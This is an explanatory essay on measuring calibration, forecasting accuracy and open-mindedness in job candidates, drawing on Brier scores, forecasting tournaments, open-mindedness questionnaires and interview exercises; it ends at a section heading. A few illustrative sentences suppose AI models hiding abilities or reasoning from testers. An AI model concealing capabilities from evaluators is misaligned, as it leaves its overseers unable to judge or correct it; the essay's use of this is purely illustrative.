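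## How well can calibration be measured in a job candidate?

An employer who doesn't want to judge candidates by their estimates of AI risk can instead look at how well they estimate things with known answers. Calibration is the easiest disposition to measure, because anyone can count how often a person's 80% claims come true. But a reliable measurement takes many claims.

### Calibration curves and Brier scores

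To draw a *calibration curve*, an employer records a candidate's answers and their stated confidence in each, groups the answers by confidence, and calculates the share of each group that was right. The graph has stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated candidate's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident candidate's points fall below it, as when only 75% of the answers they gave with 90% confidence were right.

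The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. A calibrated forecaster is right on 80% of such forecasts, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some researchers add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

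Candidates get the best average Brier score by stating their true confidence. If they believe 80% but state *q*, their expected score is 0.16 + (*q* − 0.8)², where lower is better, so claiming 95% adds about 0.02. But exaggerating can help when only the top scorer gets the job. Suppose a test has ten questions and candidates are 80% sure of each answer. An honest candidate can score no better than 0.04. One who claims 100% every time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right and scoring a perfect zero. If fifty candidates do this, about five will have perfect scores, and the employer will hire one of them. Setting a pass mark instead removes most of the temptation to exaggerate.

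Calibration is not knowledge, as the forecaster who says "30%" every morning in a town with rain on 30% of days shows. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. Now suppose that over 200 days a second forecaster says "90%" on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and "10%" on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.09 and is the only one who can help anybody decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score splits into three parts that separate the two qualities:

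Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Here *p* is a stated probability, *f* is how often events assigned that probability happened, and *b* is how often the events happen overall. The first part is the calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters. The middle part measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and it is zero for the first forecaster and 0.12 for the second. The last part is 0.21 for both, because it depends only on how often it rains.

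An employer who uses only a calibration curve might hire somebody who knows nothing. On a true/false quiz, a candidate can toss a coin for each answer, state 50% confidence every time, and come out well calibrated. Using only the Brier score might lead the employer to miss poor calibration, because modest miscalibration barely changes the score. Saying 80% when they are right 70% of the time adds only (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 to a candidate's score.

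### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a candidate gives 20 answers at 80% confidence. A calibrated candidate should get about 16 right, though luck will shift the number. The standard error, the typical distance between the share right in a sample and the long-run share, is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. A candidate whose 80% answers are right only 70% of the time should get about 14 right, which is 10 points lower, only slightly more than one standard error.

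If the employer sets the pass mark at 15 on a 20-question test, about 80% of calibrated candidates pass, and so do about 42% of overconfident ones. At 16, the figures are 63% and 24%. No pass mark on a test this short reliably separates the two groups.

A better test would wrongly fail at most 5% of calibrated candidates and wrongly pass at most 5% of those who are right 70% of the time. For that, the 10-point gap has to cover 1.645 standard errors on each side, which gives

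*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.7 × 0.3))/0.1]² ≈ 200 questions.

If the employer accepts a 10% error rate in each direction, about 120 answers at a single level of confidence are enough. A calibration curve with points at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would need several times as many.

Large errors are much easier to catch. It takes about 55 questions to distinguish a candidate who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and about 25 to distinguish the first from one who is right half the time. A short test can therefore identify wildly overconfident people, but not slightly overconfident ones. The Brier score doesn't help, because slight overconfidence adds only 0.01 to the average, while luck alone moves it by about 0.06 over 20 such questions.

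An employer can use fewer questions by combining all levels of confidence into one score, the candidate's average confidence minus the share of questions they got right. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), a study of a US government forecasting tournament held in 2018, scored 326 forecasters this way on 49 true/false questions about current affairs. It classed 41% of them as well calibrated, 39% as overconfident and 20% as underconfident. Forecasters counted as well calibrated if their score was within about 4.5 percentage points of zero. But a person who states 75% on every question, and has exactly a 75% chance of being right on each, would fall outside that range about half the time, so many of the labels may reflect luck.

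### Do good forecasters stay good?

The best evidence that people differ in forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Bashar al-Assad still being president of Syria on a given date.

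*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of these volunteers, who forecast for two years and attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Their average Brier score, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. Volunteers who did well on some questions tended to do well on others, which we would not expect if success were mostly luck. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.88.

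Mellers and colleagues also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions to close, of which people had attempted 15 on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions. This doesn't show that 15 questions are enough to judge one job candidate, because good and bad luck largely cancel out in a group of 100. By a standard formula relating a test's length to its consistency, a record of 20 questions would have a consistency of about 0.55 if a record of 121 has 0.88.

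AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept that status, and that their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by only one percentage point on average. Superforecasters may have kept their status partly because of how the project treated them. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes a strategy of moving top performers into elite teams each year, and volunteers in teams forecast better than those who worked alone.

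Forecasters' accuracy was less stable in the 2018 tournament. When the researchers split its 188 questions into halves by date, accuracy in the first half correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy in the second. One likely reason is that these volunteers forecast on an average of only about 14 questions each. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means somebody in the top half in one period has about a 62% chance of being in the top half in the next. The chance would be about 73% with a correlation of 0.65, and 50% if skill made no difference.

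A person's forecasting record soon predicts their accuracy better than a questionnaire does. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, psychological tests and demographic facts such as education explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy on later questions better than those tests and facts did. When 80 had resolved, models that included the record explained between 34% and 57% of the differences, depending on how the researchers scored accuracy. Until about 40 had resolved, the most useful item in the record was the number of forecasts a person had made, which an employer could observe within a month. That number was useful partly because people who make more forecasts return to revise old ones.

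### Short tests

Few employers can wait nine months for a record, so researchers have looked for something quicker. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), Merkle, Petrov and colleagues recruited 170 people on Facebook, gave them tests that produced 20 scores, and asked them to forecast 15 changing quantities in areas such as economics and politics. The tests included continuing a number series, reading graphs and updating a probability on new evidence. One measured *denominator neglect*, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one.

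The combined test result correlated at 0.71 with forecasting accuracy. The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, but a 38-minute selection reached 0.67 and a 17-minute selection reached 0.61. About eight months later, the researchers repeated the study with 1,194 people and 36 forecasting questions. They scored the new group with a model built on the first group's data, as an employer would have to, and the correlation was about 0.67.

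Confidence on general-knowledge questions was one of the least useful measures. It added so little information about people's overall ability that the researchers suggested leaving it out. This is awkward for employers because it is the measure that looks most like a test of calibration. The better predictors mainly involve reasoning with numbers, and someone could do well on them and still be too sure of their opinions.

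*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper from the same project led by Mark Himmelstein, combines such tasks with real forecasting questions. It reports that the one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who set the pass mark there would reject the other third.

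The hour covers only the time spent taking the test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, discusses an earlier version whose forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve. That whole version explained more than 60% of the variation, and its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The writer also notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones. Merkle and colleagues saw the same pattern, since most of their tests gave more information about people of below-average ability.

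That weakness matters for AI safety jobs because a technical interview has probably removed most of the weak reasoners already, and correlations shrink when everyone in the pool is similar. If applicants' scores varied half as widely as those of the volunteers in the larger study, the correlation would fall from 0.67 to about 0.41 by the usual formula for this effect. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, for example, needed a bachelor's degree to enter and scored almost as well as MIT students on a three-question test of resisting intuitive wrong answers. Among them, intelligence tests correlated at only 0.22 with accuracy.

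Merkle and colleagues got similar results in two studies of different people, which shows that the tests work in a new group. But an employer who rejects someone after one sitting needs to know whether that person would get the same score again, and these results don't show that.

### Does the skill carry over to AI?

In the Good Judgment Project, people who forecast well on one region or type of question tended to forecast well on others, but the questions were all about politics and economics. AI Impacts warns that the findings may not extend to technology or to events more than a few years away. In earlier research, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

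In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the subject experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred on three tests of language models a probability of 9.3% for MATH (competition mathematics problems), 7.2% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long texts). The experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a probability of 2.3% and the experts gave it 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

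This may be because good geopolitical forecasters learn to expect little change, since governments usually survive the next three months and borders usually stay where they are. In a field that moves as quickly as AI has, the same caution produces forecasts that are too low. But the four results probably share a cause, since whatever made models better at mathematics also made them better at exams. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

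General skill still matters. In the same tournament, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which puts the typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. Knowing the field doesn't guarantee accuracy. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on the institute's panel was substantially underestimating progress.

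An employer who cares about judgement on AI would therefore do better to ask candidates to forecast AI developments, such as the top score on a particular benchmark in six weeks, than election results. Even if a candidate forecast well, the employer still wouldn't know how much weight to give their estimate of catastrophe, because accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk.

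### Three instruments compared

**A general-knowledge confidence test** is the quickest option. A candidate answers 50 questions and states a confidence for each, and the employer has a result the same day. But in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, overconfidence on the current-affairs quiz correlated at only −0.13 to −0.15 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 2% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The quiz's knowledge score also had low internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.44. An employer could defensibly use the test to catch people who are certain and wrong half the time, but its ranking of everyone else would be mostly noise.

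Short-horizon forecasts test the skill more directly. Candidates might forecast 20 to 40 events that will resolve within a month and explain their reasoning. To avoid the wait, an employer could use proxy scores, which compare each forecast with the average of a large group. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) presents them as a way to evaluate forecasters in real time, and *Telling the Future* describes such methods as almost as effective as waiting for the outcomes.

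On AI questions, however, proxy scores can end up measuring whether candidates agree with other forecasters instead of how well they reason. A candidate who in 2022 gave AI a 60% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 would have been more than 50 points away from both the experts and the superforecasters. A proxy score would have marked that candidate as a poor forecaster, even though the candidate's forecast turned out to be more accurate than theirs.

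Employers also can't be sure whether a candidate or an AI made a forecast at home. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best AI systems now match elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so the model may have been copying them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of results from the forecasting site Metaculus, finds that AI systems forecast better than the public but worse than the best human forecasters.

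The dispute hardly matters to an employer, because a candidate can copy a market price as easily as a model can. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the institute's benchmark by August 2026 had clearly beaten the market price they were given. A candidate who looks up prices and submits them would look like an excellent forecaster. To guard against this, employers can choose questions that no market covers, supervise candidates while they answer, or ask in the interview why a forecast was 35% and not 60%.

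**An existing public record**, such as several years of forecasts on a site like Metaculus, is the only one of the three that could contain enough questions. Telling the Future estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which is roughly consistent with the 120 to 200 calculated for separating 80% from 70%.

A raw average from such a record can mislead, because people choose what to forecast. A calibrated forecaster who answers only questions they are 95% sure of will average about 0.05, while an equally calibrated one who answers questions they are 70% sure of will average 0.21. Forecasts also get easier as the date approaches. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by comparing each person's score with others' scores on the same question, and an employer would have to do the same. Candidates can also leave a bad record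 out of their application. Since most good candidates have never published a forecast, an employer can't infer anything from a missing record.

| Instrument | Time to a result | Evidence | Main way to distort it | What practice gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge confidence test | Same day | Overconfidence correlated at about −0.14 with accuracy | Answering 50% whenever unsure | The habit of avoiding extreme confidence |
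| Short-horizon forecasts | A month or more, unless scored against a crowd | About 0.55 consistency for 20 questions (estimate) | Copying a market price or an AI system | Familiarity with base rates and with revising forecasts |
| Public record | Immediate, if the record exists | Correlations of 0.36 to 0.65 between one period and the next | Choosing easy questions; hiding a bad record | The record itself |

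All three favour people who have already practised. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or none, and training correlated at 0.17 with accuracy, not far below the 0.22 for intelligence. According to AI Impacts, the training took only about an hour and its effects lasted at least a year. So a candidate who once took a short forecasting course has an advantage over an equally thoughtful one who hasn't. If forecasting is a more common hobby among people who already worry about AI, a calibration test would partly select for that worry, even though none of its questions mention AI risk.

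An inexperienced candidate's early results may understate how well they could do with practice. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions of the forecasting tournament and at 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had expected the correlation to fall if practice evens out differences in ability.

An employer can reduce the advantage by giving every candidate the same hour of training and a practice round with feedback before the test. It could also train the people it hires, which would cost less than a 200-question test and might improve their forecasts more.

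## How well can openness to changing one's mind be measured?

An employer can check a candidate's forecasts against what happened, but there is no similar check for openness. How far people should change their minds depends on how strong the new evidence is, and careful people disagree about that. Psychologists have mostly measured openness by asking people about their attitudes to evidence, though some have also studied how forecasters revise their estimates. An employer can watch a candidate revise an estimate in a short exercise.

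### What the questionnaires ask

The best-known questionnaires measure *actively open-minded thinking* (AOT), the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named the disposition in the 1980s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale in 1997.

People taking the test rate how much they agree with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" and "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". One version has seven statements, each rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The researcher reverses the scores for statements that favour closed-mindedness by subtracting them from 8, so a candidate who gives the first statement a 6 and the second a 2 earns 6 points on each.

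These statements describe how people should think. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, an online guide to an 11-statement version, the scale was originally meant to show that people's thinking is related to their beliefs about how they ought to think, and it is "not a measure of thinking itself". Someone can sincerely agree that people should look for reasons why they might be wrong but seldom do so themselves.

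Short versions are also imprecise. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found that the seven statements had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of only 0.47 to 0.66 in four Finnish samples. At an alpha of 0.61, the typical error is about 0.6 standard deviations in one person's score and about 0.9 in the difference between two people's scores, so a gap of that size between two candidates could easily be noise. A newer 13-statement version has an estimated alpha of 0.84, which lowers the typical error in one score to 0.4 standard deviations.

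### Open-minded people look up more

In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether AOT scores predict how well people estimate things. They compared AOT with three other traits: need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking), grit (persistence towards long-term goals) and maximising (holding out for the best option instead of a good enough one).

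In the first study, 183 people saw a screen of mixed objects, such as balls of four colours, for four seconds at a time. They could look as often as they liked before saying which type was most common and giving a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. Of the four traits, only actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted performance. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people picked the right type and 8% in how often their ranges contained the right total. High scorers did better largely because they looked more times.

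The second study, with 220 people, fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. People who had five looks picked the right type 72% of the time, compared with 61% for people who had two. People with higher AOT scores were no more accurate than others who had the same number of looks.

In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season. They could request up to ten facts about each game, but on average asked for only two. In the six games that the team with the better record won, people with high AOT scores asked for more facts, predicted better and were less overconfident. AOT scores accounted for about 4% of the differences in accuracy. In the other four games the facts were misleading, so people who asked for more of them did worse, and high scorers had no advantage.

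These effects are small, corresponding to correlations of about 0.18 to 0.28. Somebody in the top half on AOT would have a 56% to 59% chance of being in the top half on accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. An employer could observe the useful habit directly by giving candidates a decision to make and ten short documents they are free to ignore, then noting which ones they open and why they stop.

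None of the three studies asked people to give up an opinion. The participants had no stake in how many balls were on a screen, whereas an applicant to an AI safety organisation may have spent years arguing for one side.

### The bias that the questionnaires miss

Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, review 25 years of research on the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scales that Stanovich and his colleagues developed. They report that AOT predicts performance on a wide range of reasoning problems. People with higher AOT scores did better on all 20 tests in their own battery of rational thinking tests, and AOT still helped predict results on 17 of them after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

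The exception is *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support what one already believes. Researchers measure it by asking people to write arguments for and against something they support, or to rate the quality of other people's arguments on both sides. In a 2003 study, participants wrote more arguments for their own position than against it, and those with high AOT scores did so as much as everyone else. Later studies in more than one laboratory also found no link between AOT scores and myside bias. A 2016 study found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores. Another team did not reproduce that result, but it also didn't find that high scorers were closer together.

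Stanovich and Toplak call these findings "disconcerting", because avoiding myside bias is central to what Baron meant by actively open-minded thinking. They tentatively suggest that people can step back from an ordinary belief much more easily than from a conviction. Someone told that roses on another planet were always brown would readily accept it, but would argue if told that left-handed people there were morally inferior. Convictions tend to involve values and emotional commitment, and observation can seldom settle them.

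Views about AI catastrophe can easily become convictions, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100, the stakes are moral, and some people have chosen their careers because of what they believe. An employer who wants a research lead to treat a paper sceptical of AI risk as fairly as one that warns of it might give applicants a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). An applicant could sincerely agree with every open-minded statement and then find twice as many faults in the sceptical paper. The questionnaire would have missed the bias the employer wanted to detect, even if it picked up other reasoning errors.

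Some studies did find a link. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman tested how well 50 Finnish volunteers judged arguments independently of their own opinions. The results correlated fairly strongly with two groups of AOT statements, on dogmatism and on accepting new facts, but not with statements on tolerance of other people. Stanovich and West also found a moderate link between AOT and evaluating arguments in 1997. But 50 people is a small sample, and the studies that found no link used several different methods, so an employer shouldn't count on the questionnaire to detect bias toward one's own opinions.

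Openness to changing one's mind may not be a stable trait. According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show a lot of myside bias on one subject aren't especially likely to show a lot on another, and some beliefs produce more of it than others. A candidate's fairness about immigration or nuclear power would therefore be weak evidence of fairness about AI.

Some resistance to contrary evidence is also reasonable. Suppose a candidate is 95% sure of a claim, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true fall from 19:1 to 19:4, so the candidate should still be about 83% sure. Staying at 95% would be an error, but so would dropping to 20% because of one report. Stanovich and Toplak similarly argue that most people would reason better if they were more flexible, but that someone with no fixed beliefs at all would be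 in trouble, so the highest score isn't necessarily the best one.

### Does the score partly measure a worldview?

A single AOT score can also combine several attitudes. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman analysed the answers of 2,735 Finnish volunteers to a 41-statement version and found that the statements fell into four groups rather than measuring one trait. They called the groups dogmatism, fact resistance, liberalism and belief personification (judging people by their opinions), and scored all four so that higher numbers meant more openness. People who had higher scores on fact resistance were less inclined to trust intuition or believe in the supernatural, while the other three groups were related to empathy and social skills. Of two candidates with the same total, one could therefore be readier to accept awkward facts and the other more tolerant of people.

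Stanovich and Toplak have since removed many of these statements. One was about whether people should look to religious authorities on moral questions, with no matching statement about secular authorities, so secular people automatically scored higher. The word "belief" caused a similar problem. A religious person who reads it may think of God, while a secular person may think of something much easier to give up, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. In a 2020 study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation between AOT and religious belief from −0.42 to −0.20. Four of the seven statements that Haran and colleagues used contain "belief" or "beliefs". An employer who used that version would mark religious applicants down partly because of the wording, and both British and US law protect applicants from religious discrimination.

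The revised 13-statement version appears to measure one main trait, but people's scores still vary with their politics. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, report a correlation of 0.356 between scores and political liberalism. Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, describes the sample as 682 American adults recruited online. If an employer passed only people who scored above the median, about 62% of the more liberal half of such a group would pass, compared with 38% of the more conservative half.

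This doesn't mean that the questionnaire is just a test of liberalism. In the same study, liberals scored higher than conservatives on a measure of left-wing authoritarianism, but people with high AOT scores scored lower on both left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. The researchers also asked about nine doubtful claims that they expected to appeal to liberals, such as that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students. Liberals were more likely to accept each of them. People with high AOT scores were not significantly more likely to accept any of them, and were significantly less likely to accept five.

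However, Stanovich and Toplak chose all nine claims to tempt liberals, since people with high AOT scores might reject a conservative claim either because it was doubtful or because they were liberal. The study therefore can't show whether high scorers are equally good at resisting claims that tempt conservatives. The researchers also didn't ask about AI, so an employer can't tell whether people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to score higher than people who don't. If they do, a pass mark on the questionnaire would partly screen for agreement about AI risk.

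### How accurate forecasters revise

A record of someone's forecasts shows how they revised them, regardless of their views on open-mindedness. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers could revise an estimate at any time until the question closed.

Researchers measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved them, and how often they entered the same number again. Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. One of the four entries is a confirmation, and the two changes, of 20 and 36 percentage points, average 28.

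The most accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended to confirm their first estimate or make rare, large changes. People who revised often also scored higher on open-mindedness, looked at more information and improved over time. This fits the finding that open-minded people do better because they look up more information.

Small steps are harder to interpret, because the people who took them got their advantage from their first forecasts, and someone who starts near the right answer has little to correct. An employer who rewarded small steps for their own sake would penalise a candidate who raised a forecast from 5% to 70% on the day a government fell, even though that change may have been right.

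An hour of training also changed these habits. Members of the research team report in Scientific American that the project's volunteers who received it revised their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than the others.

Atanasov and colleagues also checked for excessive movement, using a benchmark that Augenblick and Rabin proposed in 2017. Under Bayes' rule, if a forecaster starts at probability *p* and revises correctly until the outcome is known, the squared changes add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who goes from 30% to 70%, back to 30%, up to 70% again and then to zero when the event doesn't happen has a total of 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.97. One such path could be bad luck, but an average near 0.97 over many questions would show overreaction. An employer can calculate this without knowing what the right estimate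 was on any given day. However, a well-calibrated forecaster who never revised before the outcome would also average 0.21, so the benchmark does not detect people who ignore news.

*Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022), a white paper from the company Good Judgment, found a similar benefit from revising. It covers a public contest with 25 questions and 2,274 forecasters. Karvetski compared first forecasts with revised ones made on the same question on the same day, so that people who had waited for more news had no advantage. Revised forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.14, against 0.18 for first forecasts (on the 0-to-1 scale).

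The largest gains came when people revised on the same day as their first forecast. Their comments suggested that some had made a mistake or misread the question, some had done more research, and others had been swayed by other people's forecasts. If openness were measured simply by counting revisions, all of these would count as openness.

Karvetski also compared what people said about themselves with what they did. In a survey, 584 of the forecasters answered ten questions designed to show whether they thought like a scientist who tests ideas or, for example, like a preacher who defends them. On the question about changing one's mind, 95% chose the scientist's answer. People who gave more such answers revised their forecasts slightly more often, but the correlation was 0.10, so the survey accounted for about 1% of the differences in how often people revised.

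If an employer already asks candidates for a month of forecasts, those forecasts measure how candidates revise their views better than a questionnaire does, and no extra test is needed. But the employer should read the candidates' reasons as well as count the changes, because a candidate who knows that frequent small revisions look good can move an estimate up and down by a point every morning.

### An updating exercise

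An employer who doesn't have a month can ask a candidate to revise one estimate during an interview. Suppose the candidate puts the chance that a particular threat model is right at 10%. The interviewer describes a research finding and asks how much more likely that finding would be if the threat were real than if it were not. If the candidate answers that it would be three times as likely, the odds should rise from 10:90 to 30:90, so the candidate's estimate should rise to 25%.

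The interviewer doesn't have to agree with the 10% or the "three times", because the exercise tests whether the candidate's own numbers are consistent. It works equally well for a candidate who starts at 2% and one who starts at 30%.

| Starting estimate | After a finding three times likelier if the threat is real | After a finding three times likelier if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 0.7% |
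| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 30% | 56% | 12.5% |

A candidate who stays at 10% is treating the finding as equally likely either way, which contradicts their answer of "three times". They may not know how to combine the numbers, or they may be willing to call evidence important but not to let it affect their view. Staying at 10% may also be reasonable if they had already read about the finding, because their 10% may already include it and they would be wrong to count it again.

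Doubts about the experiment can justify a smaller change in the candidate's estimate. Suppose the finding would appear 30% of the time if the threat were real and 10% if it were not, but a bug in the test would produce it another 30% of the time in either case. The finding is then only 1.5 times as likely if the threat is real (60% against 40%), and the candidate's estimate should rise to about 14%.

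A candidate who jumps from 10% to 60% is treating the finding as 13.5 times more likely if the threat is real. They may be overreacting to a vivid story. But perhaps they made up the 10% on the spot, and the finding made them realise it was too low. If the finding is only three times more likely when the threat is real, they should have started at 33% to end at 60%. Or perhaps their doubts rested on an assumption that the finding disproved, such as that current models can't hide anything from testers. In that case, the estimate of three times was too low.

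Any two of the three numbers determine the third, so a candidate whose numbers don't fit must have got at least one wrong. An interviewer can point out the mismatch, ask which number the candidate would change, and score the explanation. The interviewer can also write the rule on a whiteboard and provide a calculator to avoid testing arithmetic.

The exercise has a serious weakness because the candidate chooses the ratio. Someone who dislikes a finding can assign it a ratio of 1.1, do the calculation correctly, and barely change their estimate. Stanovich and Toplak argue that the way to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue is to show them evidence against a belief they hold and see how they respond. An interviewer could therefore describe two studies of similar quality, one alarming and one reassuring, and ask the candidate to assess both. A sceptic who finds the reassuring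 study convincing and the alarming one worthless should be able to explain why, and so should a worried candidate who does the opposite.

A candidate who responds more strongly to evidence on one side isn't always biased, though. Suppose a test detects a hidden ability half the time when a model has one and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when it doesn't. A detection is 25 times as likely if the model has the ability, so a candidate who was 10% confident that it does should move to about 74%. A clean result is about half as likely if the model has the ability, so the same candidate should move only from 10% to about 5%.

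None of these researchers tested an exercise like this on job applicants, so its reliability is unknown. One revision is also a very small sample of someone's behaviour. An employer would learn more from five or six short cases, including some about AI, since fairness on other subjects may not carry over to AI.

### Updating or giving in

A candidate who changes an estimate during an interview may be trying to please the person deciding whether to hire them. Suppose the candidate has given an estimate of 25%, and the interviewer says, "Most people here would put it a lot higher," without giving a reason. The candidate thinks for a moment and says 40%.

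It could be sensible for a candidate to raise their estimate that a threat is real from 25% to 40% after an interviewer mentions other people's opinions. Those opinions are evidence if well-informed people are more likely to hold them when they are true. The change doubles the odds, so the candidate is treating the remark as twice as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. That might be fair if the interviewer were an expert sincerely reporting the views of other experts. But if the interviewer says the same thing to every candidate, the remark is equally likely whether or not the threat is real, and the estimate should stay at 25%.

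When an interviewer challenges an estimate, the candidate can't know whether the interviewer disagrees or is testing them unless someone explains. The employer could tell everyone at the start that the interviewer will challenge every estimate, whether or not they agree with it. A challenge without an argument then gives the candidate no new information, and a candidate who changes their estimate because of one is giving in. Later, the interviewer can offer an actual argument, such as a flaw in a study the candidate relied on. A candidate who held firm at first but changes their estimate now is responding to reasons. One who doesn't change it either time may be stubborn or may have a good answer to the argument, so the interviewer has to ask.

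Forecasting records can't replace this part of the test. The volunteers in Atanasov and colleagues' study couldn't see one another's predictions, and nobody with power over their careers was telling them they were wrong. A forecaster who revises well alone might still give in when a director disagrees.

Candidates could also write down their estimate and reasons before the discussion and again the next day. Someone who says "good point" and gives an estimate of 40% during the discussion, then writes 25% the next day without mentioning the argument, was probably being polite. Someone who writes 38% and explains which part of the argument persuaded them has probably changed their mind.

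## Can interviewers recognise these qualities, and can candidates rehearse them?

Most employers judge openness, seriousness and commitment by talking to candidates. This works only if interviewers can recognise these qualities and candidates can't easily imitate them. Psychologists have studied job interviews for more than a century, but mainly to find out whether they predict how well people will do the job.

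### Structured and unstructured interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a common standard. *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates’ Job Outcomes*, which uses data from a Chinese IT company, describes four levels of structure, from no formal constraints to identical questions for everyone. Anthropic's culture interview has suggested but unscripted questions, so it probably falls in between.

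Structured interviews mostly use two kinds of question. A situational question describes a dilemma and asks what the applicant would do, on the theory that intentions predict behaviour. An example is "What would you do if your manager wanted to publish a result you thought was wrong?" A past-behaviour question asks what the applicant did in a real case, such as "Tell me about a time you thought a colleague's result was wrong."

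Interviewers agree more when they ask the same questions and use the same marking rules. Agreement matters because unreliable marks can't predict anything well. Suppose two interviewers see each candidate separately and their marks correlate at 0.5. One interviewer's marks then can't correlate with later performance at more than √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging both interviewers' marks raises reliability to (2 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and averaging the marks of four interviewers raises it to 0.8.

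But interviewers can also agree because they share a prejudice. If all four think the chance of an AI catastrophe is high and find sceptics a little glib, their marks will match closely. An employer who checked only whether the marks matched would conclude that the interview was working.

### How well interviews predict performance

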